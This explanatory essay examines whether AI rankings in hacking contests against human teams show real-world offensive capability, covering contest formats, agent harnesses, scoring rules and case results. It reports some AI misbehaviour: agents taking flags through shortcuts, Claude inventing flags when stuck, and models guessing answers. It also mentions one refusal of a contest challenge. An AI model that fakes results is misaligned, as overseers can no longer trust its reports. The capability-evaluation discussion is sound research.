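# What Competition Rankings Against Human Teams Reveal About Real-World AI Offensive Capability

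## How hacking contests work and what people infer from a placement

In a hacking contest, entrants look for weaknesses in software, networks or encrypted data, and the organisers rank them by the problems they solve or the flaws they report. These contests developed as games and training for people, and the DEF CON security conference has held a well-known one since 1996. AI systems now enter them too, alone or as tools of a human team. Companies, researchers and journalists cite the resulting placement, or leaderboard rank, as evidence of what AI could do in a real attack. The strength of that evidence depends first on the tasks set in the contest.

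### Capture the flag

In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), teams solve security problems and prove each solution by submitting a hidden string, the flag. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found that most contests use the Jeopardy format, in which teams have a day or a few days to attempt separate, static challenges, each worth points, in almost any order. The usual categories are reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), attacks on a running program or a website, cryptography, and forensics (recovering hidden information from a file or a recording of network traffic).

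In an easy reverse-engineering challenge, the contest site might offer a small program that asks for a password and rejects every guess. The player checks the file type and searches the file for readable text, but finds only the rejection message and no password. Next the player opens the program in a disassembler, a tool that translates machine code into readable instructions, and finds the routine that compares the typed password with a stored one. The stored copy is scrambled because the program applies a simple arithmetic operation to each character before comparing. The operation is reversible, so the player writes a few lines of code to undo it and recovers a string in the format the organisers announced, typically the contest's name followed by text in curly brackets. The player pastes the string into the scoring site, which awards the points without a human judge.

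The site checks only the submitted string. A player, human or AI, who guesses half the flag or finds it in a file the organisers forgot to delete earns the same points as one who reverse-engineered the program. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traced the steps six models took on several collections of CTF challenges. On Cybench, a widely used collection, the median share of recovered flags that counted as genuine solves was 62%; the models got the others through shortcuts.

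### Other formats

In the attack-defence format, teams attack each other's live services while protecting their own. All teams receive the same vulnerable server software. CTFd's *What is Capture The Flag?* explains that they score by extracting other teams' flags, defending their own and keeping their servers working, so a team cannot win by switching everything off. Janse van Rensburg and Baker consider this format closer to real security work than Jeopardy, which they call "more gamified", but say organisers can largely fix this by choosing suitable challenges. Attack-defence contests are expensive to run and hard to scale. Only one of the 22 notable events that Janse van Rensburg and Baker analysed closely was purely attack-defence.

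In network-defence contests, teams defend but do not attack. In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), a team of up to eight students defends a network against professional penetration testers, people whose job is to break into systems with permission. Under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), teams earn points by keeping services running and completing business tasks, and lose points when the attackers succeed. Any team that attacks a system outside its own network faces immediate disqualification. A high placement is therefore evidence of defensive skill, and of offensive skill only to the extent that the two rely on the same knowledge.

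A bug bounty is a programme that pays or credits outsiders for reporting security flaws in real systems. Participants pick their own targets and report flaws whenever they find them, so there is no common set of problems or fixed end. HackerOne's *Reputation* describes scoring on one large platform, where participants gain points when a company accepts a report, gain more for larger payments, and lose points for invalid reports and spam. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* lists separate rankings by country, by class of flaw, by type of target and for newcomers, so a "top" placement there means little without the name of the board and the period it covers.

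Vulnerability-finding contests test entrants on real software. At Pwn2Own, entrants prepare attacks on fully patched commercial products and demonstrate them live. The organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, allows three attempts of ten minutes each and calls for zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker; a known flaw may earn a reduced prize. The May 2026 event in Berlin produced 47 zero-days, according to TrendAI, the company behind the contest. The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, admitted only automated systems. They searched real open-source code for flaws that the organisers had planted, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they found 54 of 63, along with 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The systems were not ranked against human teams, so their placements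 only compare machines with one another.

### How an AI takes part

A language model by itself only produces text. To compete, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Together they form an agent, which runs tools and takes many steps towards a goal on its own. On the password program described above, the model writes a command to identify the file, and the harness runs it and returns the output. The model then has the harness disassemble the program, uses the disassembly to write the unscrambling code, and passes the result to a submission tool. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used about the simplest workable set-up, with a command line, the Python programming language and a submit tool that accepted three tries.

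Competition systems are often far more elaborate. Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, describes harnesses that download challenges from the contest site, assign planning, execution and checking to separate agents, and record failed ideas so that no agent repeats them. Some run several models on the same challenge at once and pass useful discoveries between them. The leaderboard rank of such a system reflects its engineering as well as the model.

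An AI system also has an operator, who starts it and may do much more. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) shows how much this role can vary, even among Claude's entries. In one contest in March 2025, the researcher in charge launched Claude 32 minutes late, then went back to moving house while it solved challenges alone. In another that month, a researcher spent part of the time typing challenges into an ordinary chat window and discussing them with Claude. Progress was much faster once Claude had direct access to a standard set of security tools.

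Elicitation means getting the best performance a model is capable of on a task, and teams put very different amounts of effort into it. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe a contest in which two teams each solved 19 of the 20 challenges, though one had spent about 500 hours developing its harness and the other 17 hours. They also cite a case where the harness mattered much more. Meta first reported a 5% success rate on one type of memory-error task, and Google's Project Zero raised it to 100% with straightforward changes to the agent.

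### The argument from placement to danger

The Decoder generalized from two contests in its headline, *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. Petrov and Volkov make a serious case for paying attention to such results, arguing that a head-to-head result is easier for policymakers to interpret than a benchmark score. Anyone can picture an AI finishing ahead of most human teams, but few people outside the field know what 60% on a given test implies.

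That picture, however, is a picture of a contest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies the theory of educational and psychological testing to machine learning, holds that an inference from a score needs explicit conditions that warrant it. For the inference from a placement to real-world danger there are six:

1. **The tasks fairly sample offensive skill.** A contest made up of cryptography puzzles is weak evidence about breaking into a company's network.
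2. **The rank reflects skill and not the scoring rules.** Speed bonuses, tie-breaks and the weighting of challenges can all move an entrant up or down without any change in what it can do.
3. **The humans it beat were able and trying.** A field of experts who play for the whole weekend sets a different standard from one in which many teams sign up and drift away.
4. **The AI did the work itself.** If the operator chose the approach or corrected the mistakes, the placement belongs partly to the operator.
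5. **The tasks were new to it.** A model that met a challenge, its solution or a close copy in training may recall the answer. This is contamination, and it inflates scores.
6. **The conditions resembled an operation.** Real attackers must find their own targets, work around defenders and live with the consequences of being noticed.

The conclusion is that the AI could do harm outside the contest comparable to what the people it beat could do.

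The premises support the conclusion to varying degrees but do not prove it. If one fails, the placement becomes weaker evidence, but the AI may still be dangerous, and other evidence may show that it is. Some failures, such as contamination, make an entrant look better than it is. Others, such as a poor harness or a late start, make it look worse, and a quirk of scoring can do either.

### Four meanings of offensive capability

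How much each premise matters depends on what "comparable harm" means, and people use the idea of offensive capability for at least four things.

The narrowest capability is solving isolated problems, where the system is given a target that contains a flaw and has to find and exploit it. A placement in a Jeopardy-style contest measures this fairly directly, and the inference barely depends on the sixth premise.

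Saying that an agent can complete a whole intrusion unaided is a much stronger claim. The attacker has to select a target, gain a foothold, acquire higher privileges, move from machine to machine and reach the data or controls it wants, without setting off a response. Small failure rates compound over such a sequence. If an intrusion takes ten steps and an agent succeeds at each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it completes the whole chain about 35% of the time. Retries raise that figure, but in a live network a failed attempt can alert the defenders. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) found that performance on individual steps does not reliably predict performance on the full chain.

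A system may also matter by making a human attacker more effective, which is called uplift, even if it never completes an intrusion itself. TrendAI reports that most contestants at Pwn2Own in Berlin used AI agents somewhere in their work, and Anthropic says it banned a user with limited coding ability who was developing malware with Claude's help. The fourth premise loses most of its importance for uplift, because the result of a mixed team of people and AI may be better evidence than that of an AI alone, provided there is a similar team without AI to compare it with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of its own model, calls strong CTF performance "necessary but not sufficient evidence" of real-world uplift. "Necessary" may be too strong, because a model that writes persuasive fraudulent emails helps an attacker, and CTFs rarely test for that. Janse van Rensburg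 and Baker could not find a specific non-technical challenge in the events they surveyed.

The last step is actual harm, such as stolen money, leaked records, or a hospital without its computers. This depends on who has the system and what they want, how quickly victims repair their software, and whether defenders use the same AI to find the flaws first. No contest measures those things, so a placement can be evidence about actual harm only by being evidence of one of the narrower capabilities.

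### Ecological and predictive validity

Two ideas from psychology help in judging whether contest results carry over to real attacks. Ecological validity is how closely the conditions of a test resemble the setting to which people apply its results. If a clinic wants to know whether a patient with a brain injury can manage at home, asking the patient to memorise a list of unrelated words has low ecological validity, while a simulated trip round a supermarket has more.

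Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts later performance outside the test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines it for AI as whether an evaluation score predicts performance in real deployment. The word list would have high predictive validity if the patients who did badly on it were the ones who later struggled with cooking and shopping, even if the list barely resembles either activity. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, note that researchers who study clinical testing often use "ecological validity" to mean predictive validity, which makes the two easy to confuse.

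The difference between ecological and predictive validity matters for hacking contests because most criticism of them is about how little they resemble real attacks. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), by the team behind an AI that reached the top ten of an industrial-security CTF, lists typical objections: every challenge has a known solution, mistakes have no consequences, the puzzles never adapt, and the contest ends after 48 hours. These features lower ecological validity but don't settle predictive validity, since an artificial puzzle can still predict success in real attacks if both depend on the same underlying skill. To find out, researchers would need to check whether, across a range of AI systems, better contest results go with better results in realistic intrusions.

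Holleman and colleagues also object to vague appeals to "the real world" and ask researchers to name the context they care about. This advice applies well to hacking contests. Pwn2Own closely resembles the search for unknown flaws in a web browser but hardly resembles a weeks-long ransomware attack on a hospital, so whether it is realistic depends on the context.

### Three readings of the evidence

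Specialists disagree about whether contest results overstate or understate capability. Some think they overstate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that benchmark scores often overestimate how useful AI systems are in changing, real-world settings, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* suggests that tests built from CTF challenges may do the same.

Others think contest results understate AI capability. Petrov and Volkov point to models that did far better once someone improved the harness, and Anthropic warns that naive testing can underestimate a model.

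A third group doubts that the contests still measure much. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by the developers of an agent that had won a string of CTF successes, calls Jeopardy contests obsolete as tests because such agents now dominate them, but acknowledges that a significant gap remains between winning and operating in live systems. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a large 2026 contest used AI agents. A rank among those teams therefore no longer compares an AI with unaided people.

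These readings can be true at the same time because they may concern different capabilities. If a model competed with a hastily built harness, its placement may understate how well it solves isolated problems and still overstate its chances of carrying out a whole intrusion.

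## How the choice of tasks decides where an AI places

Inferring danger from an AI's placement assumes, first, that a contest's tasks are a fair sample of offensive skill. One way to test this assumption is to enter the same AI in several contests a few weeks apart, so that the tasks change much more than the AI does. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, and Palisade Research, Petrov and Volkov's group, each made a series of entries that came close to such a test. Results varied widely within both series.

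### Claude's seven contests

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests between February and June 2025, apparently with little planning about which ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), Keane Lucas of the company's red team entered Claude on a whim in PicoCTF, a Carnegie Mellon University contest aimed at high-school students, after noticing that the contest had started. The table lists Anthropic's published results.

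| Contest | Date (2025) | Audience | Field | Challenges solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDC Western Regional qualifier | 8 February | College teams, defence only | 28 teams | Not applicable | 10th |
| PicoCTF | 7–17 March | High-school students | 10,460 teams | 32 of 41 | 297th |
| AI vs. Humans | 14–16 March | AI agents and human enthusiasts | 161 teams | 19 of 20 | 30th |
| CCDC Western Regional | 28 March | Qualified college teams, defence only | 9 teams | Not applicable | 6th |
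| PlaidCTF | 4 April | Experienced teams | Not stated | 0 | Not stated |
| DEF CON qualifier | 12–14 April | Leading expert teams | Not stated | 0 | Not stated |
| Airbnb | 24–26 June | Invited teams from technology companies | About 180 teams | 15 of 30 | 39th |

The two CCDC events tested defence, so only the other five contests are relevant to offensive capability. Claude's CCDC places are also hard to compare with those of the human teams. In the qualifier, attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than its rivals, and in the regional round, Claude did not have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras.

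Among the other five, the steepest fall was between PicoCTF and PlaidCTF. Claude was ahead of about 97% of the teams when PicoCTF closed on 17 March, but it entered PlaidCTF on 4 April and solved nothing. DEF CON's *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk about the entries, mentions that Claude made up flags at PlaidCTF when it was stuck. A week later, it also solved nothing in the qualifying round for DEF CON's own contest. The challenges were harder, since PicoCTF begins with problems for beginners and PlaidCTF offers beginners very little, and Claude had no reason to become worse at hacking in under three weeks.

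However, the zeros are weaker evidence of inability than they look, because about 70% of the teams that entered PlaidCTF also solved nothing. A test so hard that most entrants score zero has a floor effect, meaning that it cannot distinguish an entrant who nearly solved several problems from one who understood none of them. An easy test has the opposite problem, a ceiling effect, in which all the able entrants score near the top. Claude's result at PlaidCTF puts an upper limit on what it could do in April 2025 but doesn't show how far below that limit it was.

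The Airbnb contest fell between these extremes. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first 60 minutes and rose to 4th place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th as other teams kept scoring. The challenges evidently divided into a group that Claude could solve quickly and a group that it mostly could not solve even with two more days. If the organisers had set only the first group, Anthropic could have reported a place near the top of a field from well-known technology companies, while a contest with only the second group would have produced a result much like the one at PlaidCTF.

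### Palisade's two events

The AI vs. Humans contest in Anthropic's table was the first of two events at which Palisade organised a track for AI entrants. Palisade ran the contest with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking contests and training. Teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges, and Palisade offered $7,500 in prizes for the AI teams.

Petrov and Volkov say they wanted to make it as easy as possible for AI teams to take part, so they used only cryptography and reverse engineering challenges that an entrant could complete entirely on its own computer. To set the difficulty, they ran one of Palisade's own agents, React&Plan, on older tasks in the Hack The Box style and aimed for a level at which it would solve about half.

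The agents did much better than that. React&Plan itself solved 14 of the 20, or 70%. Of the seven agents that Petrov and Volkov list, four solved 19, one solved 18 and two solved 14. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) counts eight AI teams, five of them with 19 solves. Palisade's recruitment figures, including its own two agents, also add up to eight entrants, so its list of seven probably leaves one out. On either count, most AI entrants missed only one challenge.

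That one challenge limited how high an AI could place. Hack The Box reports that 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges, and the best AI entrant, an agent called CAI, came 20th. Without it, CAI would have tied those 19 teams on solves, and speed would have determined the order. A few more challenges like it could have moved CAI well down the table. It was also the hardest challenge for people, with a solve rate of about 14% among participating human teams, according to Anthropic.

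Nobody has established why the agents failed on it. Hack The Box guesses that solving it may have required inspecting a program's memory while it ran, or reassembling code that the author had deliberately scrambled. The first guess relies on the claim that AI agents read code without running it, which is doubtful for an agent whose harness gives it a command line. Elsewhere in the same article, the company attributes the failure to the format of the data.

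The second event, Cyber Apocalypse, began five days after the first ended. It was Hack The Box's annual contest, with 8,129 human teams, 18,369 players and 62 challenges of many kinds. About two thirds of the challenges required entrants to interact with remote machines. Two AI teams took part with four agents, three of which had also competed in AI vs. Humans.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans: solved | Place | Cyber Apocalypse: solved | Place |
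|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20 (95%) | 20th | 20 of 62 (32%) | 859th |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 of 20 (95%) | 21st | 5 of 62 (8%) | 2,496th |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 of 20 (70%) | 66th | 2 of 62 (3%) | 3,199th |
| Palisade Aider | Did not enter | – | 3 of 62 (5%) | 2,953rd |

CAI and Palisade's version of Claude Code, a commercial coding agent with instructions for solving CTF challenges, performed almost equally well in the first contest. In the second, CAI solved four times as many challenges. Petrov and Volkov attribute the poor results of Palisade's agents to the harness, which they had not designed to interact with external machines. This weakness could not have shown in AI vs. Humans, because none of its challenges required such interaction. Palisade's decision to keep entry simple was reasonable for a pilot, but it meant that the contest did not test an ability attackers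 need to break into another machine, and any inference to real intrusions depends on that ability.

The low scores in Cyber Apocalypse are a poor guide to the underlying models for the same reason. Judging by CAI's 20 solves, a better harness might have raised them considerably. The comparison is strong evidence that a near-perfect score on one set of contest tasks can predict very little about the score on another set a week later.

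### Task features that favour AI

Remote access was a problem for particular harnesses, and engineers can fix it. Other features of contest tasks suit language models more generally. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) identifies several by comparing CTF challenges with the security firm's ordinary work of testing clients' systems. Its author, a tester at the firm, had just played in a contest with AI help.

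Quick automatic checking is probably the most important factor. An agent working on a CTF challenge usually knows when it has succeeded, because the flag has a recognisable format and the contest site accepts or rejects it immediately. If the agent tries to unscramble a stored password with the wrong formula, it gets gibberish and can try a different one. It can repeat this many times without asking anyone, and an operator can run several copies at once. Checking is much harder in professional testing. Include Security gives the example of a web page that seems to reveal private data, when the company meant the data to be public. An automatic check can't settle this because the answer depends on what the company intended.

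AI also does better on challenges that rely on a known technique. Many challenges put new details around a standard weakness, so the main difficulty is recognising it, and the rest is careful execution. Experienced people benefit from this too. When Petrov and Volkov asked the fastest human teams in AI vs. Humans how they had kept pace with the agents, the players said they already knew the standard techniques. A language model has the advantage of training on a large public stock of solutions. Include Security reports that challenges with fewer published solutions, such as those on breaking symmetric ciphers (which use one key for both encryption and decryption), have held up better against AI. AI also has trouble with challenges deep inside poorly documented software, especially where the documentation contradicts the code.

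Size matters because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A typical challenge is a single program, a website with fewer than ten addresses to examine, or an encryption scheme of about 200 lines, any of which fits in that window. A client's system may have millions of lines of code, some of which the tester cannot see or run.

In defensive contests, Claude lost track of its work when the material outgrew its context window. One server in the CCDC regional round displayed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in. The fish, drawn in text characters, filled Claude's context window, and the harness replaced the contents with a summary. Claude continued from the summary without remembering that it had been trying to log in, and it never got into that server. In the eight-hour qualifier, repeated summaries eventually led Claude to write pages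 of mock philosophy about the nature of security instead of working. These were failures of 2025 models in a defensive setting, but attackers also have to keep track of many machines over long periods.

The 2026 BSidesSF contest shows what AI can do when most of the tasks have the favourable features. BSidesSF is a long-running Jeopardy contest in San Francisco with challenges of easy to medium difficulty. In 2025 only the winning team came close to solving everything. In 2026, Include Security reports, 16 teams solved every challenge and every challenge had at least 25 solves, although the set was not much easier than before. The top ten teams had automated the whole process. The firm's tester used a much simpler setup, consisting of a $100-a-month Claude Code subscription, a standard set of tools, and a one-line instruction to solve the challenge and track progress. This setup solved everything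 except a few challenges in open-source intelligence, which means finding information in public sources such as photographs and web pages.

A contest with so many perfect scores has a ceiling effect, so its ranking is weak evidence of who can solve harder problems. The tester, who came fifth in 2025 playing alone, estimated that the same unaided skill would have placed about 75th in 2026.

### The hardest contests since 2025

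The zeros at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier came from models of spring 2025 and don't show the present limit of AI. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, a white paper on AI in hacking contests, starts from that spring's AI vs. Humans contest, where AI was competitive with strong human players but behind the best, and reports that the gap narrowed over the rest of the year.

The change reached the top contests slowly at first. Include Security reports that players at DEF CON in August 2025 solved two challenges with major help from language models, but found them little use on the others. By December, agents could apparently solve the cryptography challenges at hxp, another contest for expert teams, without human help. But in April 2026 the firm still judged that AI working alone could not solve most challenges at this level. Members of Organizers, a leading team that now plays less often,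 told the firm's tester that the top contests still included hard problems that language models could not solve.

Players at the level just below describe a sharper change. In sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026* (2026), an organiser of the RITSEC contest recalls that almost all their friends thought nobody could place well in the 2026 qualifier run by the team DiceGang without letting a language model do at least some of the solving. OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* calls DEF CON 2025 an "early warning shot" and says the trend has since accelerated.

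The DEF CON qualifier of May 2026 had 686 teams. Its rules allowed AI assistance as long as people led the work, so its ranking is not a direct follow-up to Claude's earlier zero. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), one team's account of the event, describes where AI helped and where it did not on two challenges. The joint Brazilian team of about 73 people placed 28th with 20 solves.

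One challenge consisted of a 20-second radio recording, supposedly from the handheld devices that students use to answer quiz questions in class. The team correctly worked out how the signal jumped between frequencies and isolated 68 short tones. It then looked for student numbers and answers, because a real system would need them. When there were too many possible readings to check, the team handed the search to AI agents, which tried grouping the tones, decoding them under several schemes and measuring the gaps between them, but none of this produced readable text. The actual solution was to convert each tone directly to a character and discard everything except lowercase letters and underscores. The team thought this was a poor puzzle because the answer contradicted the story. The challenge also shows that tireless searching helps only if the searcher thinks to try the right reading.

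The other challenge began with photographs of paper strips. Each strip carried part of a recording of network traffic, printed as rows of numbers. This was a reference to an old joke standard for sending internet data by pigeon. Many team members typed out the numbers by hand. The reconstructed traffic pointed to a website, but the strips lacked the eight-character code needed to log in as its administrator, which had about 4.3 billion possible values.

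A team member then realised that the message's checksum could narrow down the missing characters. A checksum is a short number sent with network traffic and calculated from a message's contents so that the recipient can detect errors. Only a small share of the possible codes would produce the checksum on the strip. In the team's later reconstruction, 34,800 remained, few enough to try on the website. The first attempts failed because the calculation also depended on the exact time the website had sent the message, which was missing too. Another member asked an AI agent to infer that time from the timing data in neighbouring messages. Its answer was right to the second, and the team got the flag. The agent supplied one necessary step, while people did the transcription and had the main idea.

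Unlike the DEF CON qualifier, Codegate 2026 had an AI competing by itself against a strong field. In the general division of the final, held in Seoul on 23 and 24 July, 20 human teams played for 24 hours against an agent developed by the Korean university KAIST and the contest's own security forum. Nineteen of the human teams had qualified online, and the other was the previous year's winner. The AI was invited and did not have to qualify. It finished 18th, as 김 (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*.

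Its position changed a good deal during the contest. 김 (2026), in *[현장] "KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"*, a report from the hall on the first day, puts the agent in 18th place at 11 a.m. and in 7th by 2 p.m., after it had briefly ranked even higher, all without human intervention. The later fall resembles Claude's in the Airbnb contest, and the likely explanation is the same: an agent solves what it can early on, while people keep working through the harder problems. But the early rise may have partly reflected other teams' delays in submitting answers, since a representative of the company running the event said that many teams had solved challenges and were holding back their answers to check them.

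유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports the assessment that AI has yet to surpass human strategy and judgement on complex problems. The agent's 18th place supports only the narrower conclusion that this agent did not. The same article says that strategies for combining several AI models influenced who won, so at least some of the agent's rivals were using AI too. A stronger model or harness might have done better. The same agent came second in the junior division, against individual competitors under 19. That contest lasted 12 hours instead of 24 and had different opponents, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of the tasks. A headline could still depend heavily on which result a journalist picked.

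Organisers have also begun to choose challenges to defeat AI. At the first DEF CON Singapore, in April 2026, 50 finalists had six hours to solve five challenges on site. One finalist writes in *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026) that the organisers said they had worked hard to keep language models from solving the challenges easily, and names two of Anthropic's strongest models as particular concerns. Holding the contest in person gave the organisers options that an online event lacks. An AI's failure on tasks chosen to defeat it would be as hard to generalise from as its success on tasks chosen to suit it.

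These reports suggest that by mid-2026 AI had largely mastered easy and medium contests and was solving a growing share of the challenges in hard ones, but still trailed the best human teams, many of which now used AI. Help Net Security found a similar pattern in Hack The Box's 2026 comparison, where teams with AI solved challenges faster but the top human team solved more of them. AI's position at the very top is less certain. We can't infer from Claude's failure in 2025 how an autonomous agent would do at PlaidCTF 2026, or from the two AI-assisted solves at DEF CON in August 2025 what would happen in the 2026 finals. Even the Codegate result predates the models released in the autumn.

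### Ranks compared with benchmark scores

Petrov and Volkov argue that a contest result is easier to interpret than a benchmark score because people attempt the same tasks over the same period, so the rank accounts for how hard the tasks were. They also note that organisers hold hundreds of CTFs a year, so adding AI tracks would be a cheap way to gather evidence, including data on how long people take to solve each challenge.

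Their own results give this argument some support. CAI solved 95% of the challenges in AI vs. Humans but only 32% in Cyber Apocalypse. Its rank among registered teams fell only from about the top 5% to about the top 10%, because most human teams also solved few of the challenges in Cyber Apocalypse. Unlike a raw score, a rank adjusts for tasks being harder for everyone.

A rank does not correct for tasks that are harder for one side than for the other. Suppose that an agent solves 95% of the challenges it can complete on its own computer and 10% of those that involve a remote machine, while a human team solves 60% of each. In a contest of 20 local challenges, the agent would solve 19 on average and the team 12. In a contest of 21 local and 41 remote challenges, the agent would solve about 24 and the team about 37. The order reverses even though neither side's skill has changed. The organiser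 chooses the mix of challenges, and with these invented figures the agent comes out ahead whenever more than about 59% of them are local.

An organiser has only limited control over the results. Palisade aimed for a contest in which its own agent would solve half the challenges, but the agent solved 70% and several others solved 95%. Using local tasks did not guarantee AIs a high place either, since strong human teams also solved them. But the choice of tasks does determine which abilities can affect the results. In AI vs. Humans, neither humans nor AIs could earn points for skill at attacking websites or remote machines.

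Benchmarks have the same problem, because people choose their tasks too. The remedy for both is to look at results challenge by challenge. Palisade published the performance data from AI vs. Humans, including which challenges the agents and human teams each solved, and how quickly. Researchers could use this data, but not a placement alone, to work out how the ranking would change if the contest had contained, say, half as much cryptography.

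## How scores become ranks

A leaderboard position is evidence of skill only if the scoring rules reward skill. This is the second premise in inferring danger from placement. Organisers decide how many points each challenge is worth, whether to reward speed and how much to penalise wrong answers.

### From solves to points

The simplest rule gives each challenge a fixed value, which the organisers set in advance according to how hard they expect it to be. Fixed values were the norm in the events that Janse van Rensburg and Baker examined closely in 2021. According to Include Security, most contests now use dynamic scoring, a rule by which a challenge is worth fewer points the more teams solve it. CTFd's *Dynamic Value* gives the formula in CTFd's own contest software, which amounts to this:

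value = initial − (initial − minimum) × (solves ÷ decay)²

Here "decay" is the number of solves at which a challenge reaches its minimum value. The software rounds the result up. Suppose challenges start at 500 points and fall to a minimum of 100 after 50 solves. A challenge with 25 solves is still worth 400 points, because the value drops slowly at first. A challenge that only one team has solved is worth the full 500.

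Suppose an agent solves 16 easy challenges, each solved by more than 50 teams. It scores 16 × 100 = 1,600 points. A human team solves 12 of the same challenges and two hard ones that no one else solves, so it scores 12 × 100 + 2 × 500 = 2,200. The agent loses by 600 points despite solving two more challenges. If every challenge had been worth 100 points, the agent would have won by 1,600 to 1,400.

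There is a good case for ranking the human team higher, since solving challenges that nobody else can solve is a sign of skill. But the ranking also depends on what other teams do, because CTFd applies each reduction in a challenge's value to teams that have already solved it as well as to later ones. If 44 teams eventually solve each of the two hard challenges, their value falls to 191 points each, the human team's score drops to 1,582, and the agent overtakes it although neither has submitted anything new.

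This matters more as AI use spreads, because entrants who run similar models tend to solve the same challenges, which pushes the value of those challenges towards the minimum. Include Security reports that this is why the problems AI can't solve still decide the winner at the hardest contests. An agent could therefore improve from one year to the next and still fall in rank because its rivals had adopted the same model.

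Some rules reward the first team to solve a challenge. SHEcurity CTF's *Scoring Formula* (2026) adds 20 points for a first solve, which is small compared with the starting value of 500. MITRE's *Scoring System*, for a contest with an attack phase, gives all the points for a flag to the first team that captures it, then splits them as other teams capture it too.

Language models are prone to guessing, so penalties for wrong answers matter when they compete. One entrant in AI vs. Humans told Petrov and Volkov about adjusting the agent's instructions to stop it from guessing flags from their likely meaning. SHEcurity CTF deducts 50 points for each wrong submission, so a single guess at a 100-point challenge gains points on average only if its chance of being right is above one in three. For a 500-point challenge, the threshold is about 9%. *General Rules*, from a contest for teams of up to four,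 instead warns of a temporary lockout after wrong flags. Where wrong answers carry no penalty, an entrant that keeps guessing can gain points that a more careful one does not.

### Ties and the value of speed

When teams have equal scores, the faster one usually ranks higher. The four agents that solved 19 challenges in AI vs. Humans came 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd, so timing alone spread them over 14 places. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025), the first paper on the agent of that name, reports that the agent captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team. That lead earned the agent first place among the AIs and a $750 prize.

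Claude started 32 minutes late in the same contest and finished 30th of 161 teams and fourth of the eight AI teams. Anthropic estimates that with a prompt start it would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams. That estimate does not quite fit the leaderboard that Petrov and Volkov published, where other agents came 20th and 21st, because Claude would have had to finish 20th or higher to beat them both. The exact number of places it lost is uncertain, but the delay was longer than the gap between the top two AI teams.

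As contests become easier for AI, speed matters more to the ranking. At BSidesSF 2026, 16 teams solved everything, so solving speed determined their order. Include Security concludes that winning took more agents, better agents and faster processors, all of which cost money. Help Net Security reports that perfect scores also became more common in Hack The Box's annual benchmark contest, rising from two teams in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026, although the challenges changed as well. OtterSec argues that once AI approaches the maximum score, differences between teams are "essentially a fluke". This claim is slightly too strong for BSidesSF, where the fastest teams had invested in automation, but a ranking decided by speed still mainly measures infrastructure.

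### What helps and hurts machines

An operator can run many copies of an agent at once. Anthropic had several copies of Claude working on different challenges in AI vs. Humans, and suggests that using one for each of the 20 challenges might have been faster. Human teams also divide up the work, and some are very large. BSidesSF set no limit on team size because its organisers thought they couldn't enforce one (CTFtime, 2026). But starting another copy of a model is much easier than finding another expert, and the copies don't need sleep, which is an advantage in a 48-hour contest.

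Repeated attempts can make a weak solver rank like a strong one. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each independent try has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 tries. The scoreboard then shows one solve, as it would for an agent that succeeded on its first try.

Attempts and copies cost money, and entrants differ greatly in what they can spend. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes entering an agent called BoxPwnr in a Hack The Box contest for AI teams. To save money, 0ca started with a free model running on six machines. That model solved eight challenges before 0ca moved to stronger paid models. On the last day, 0ca tried another coding agent for the first time, and it solved two hard and two medium challenges. The entry finished fifth. 0ca mainly regretted not running several systems in parallel on every challenge from the start.

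Real attackers can also run copies of a model, retry and work through the night, so these advantages are relevant to danger, but only as far as the attacker's budget allows.

Other features of contests make an AI look less capable than it is. At the Dragos OT contest, on the security of industrial equipment, people had to fetch the challenges for CAI and submit its flags. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* describes one case in which the flag appeared on screen 26 seconds after the agent began, but the contest server received it more than six minutes later, after the agent had run further checks and a person had submitted the answer. Refusals also lower a model's rank without showing that it lacks the skill. In the same paper's comparison, which comes from a competitor of Anthropic, Claude Code refused to work on a forensics challenge that CAI went on to analyse.

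### CAI's peak and final ranks

The Spanish company Alias Robotics develops CAI and sells access to the agent and to alias1, the specialised model behind CAI's later results. *Cybersecurity AI*, the company's paper on five contests in 2025, describes CAI as "achieving Rank #1 at multiple events" and consistently outperforming thousands of human teams, and it also lists the final ranks.

| Contest | Field | Time active | Best rank | Final rank |
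|---|---|---|---|---|
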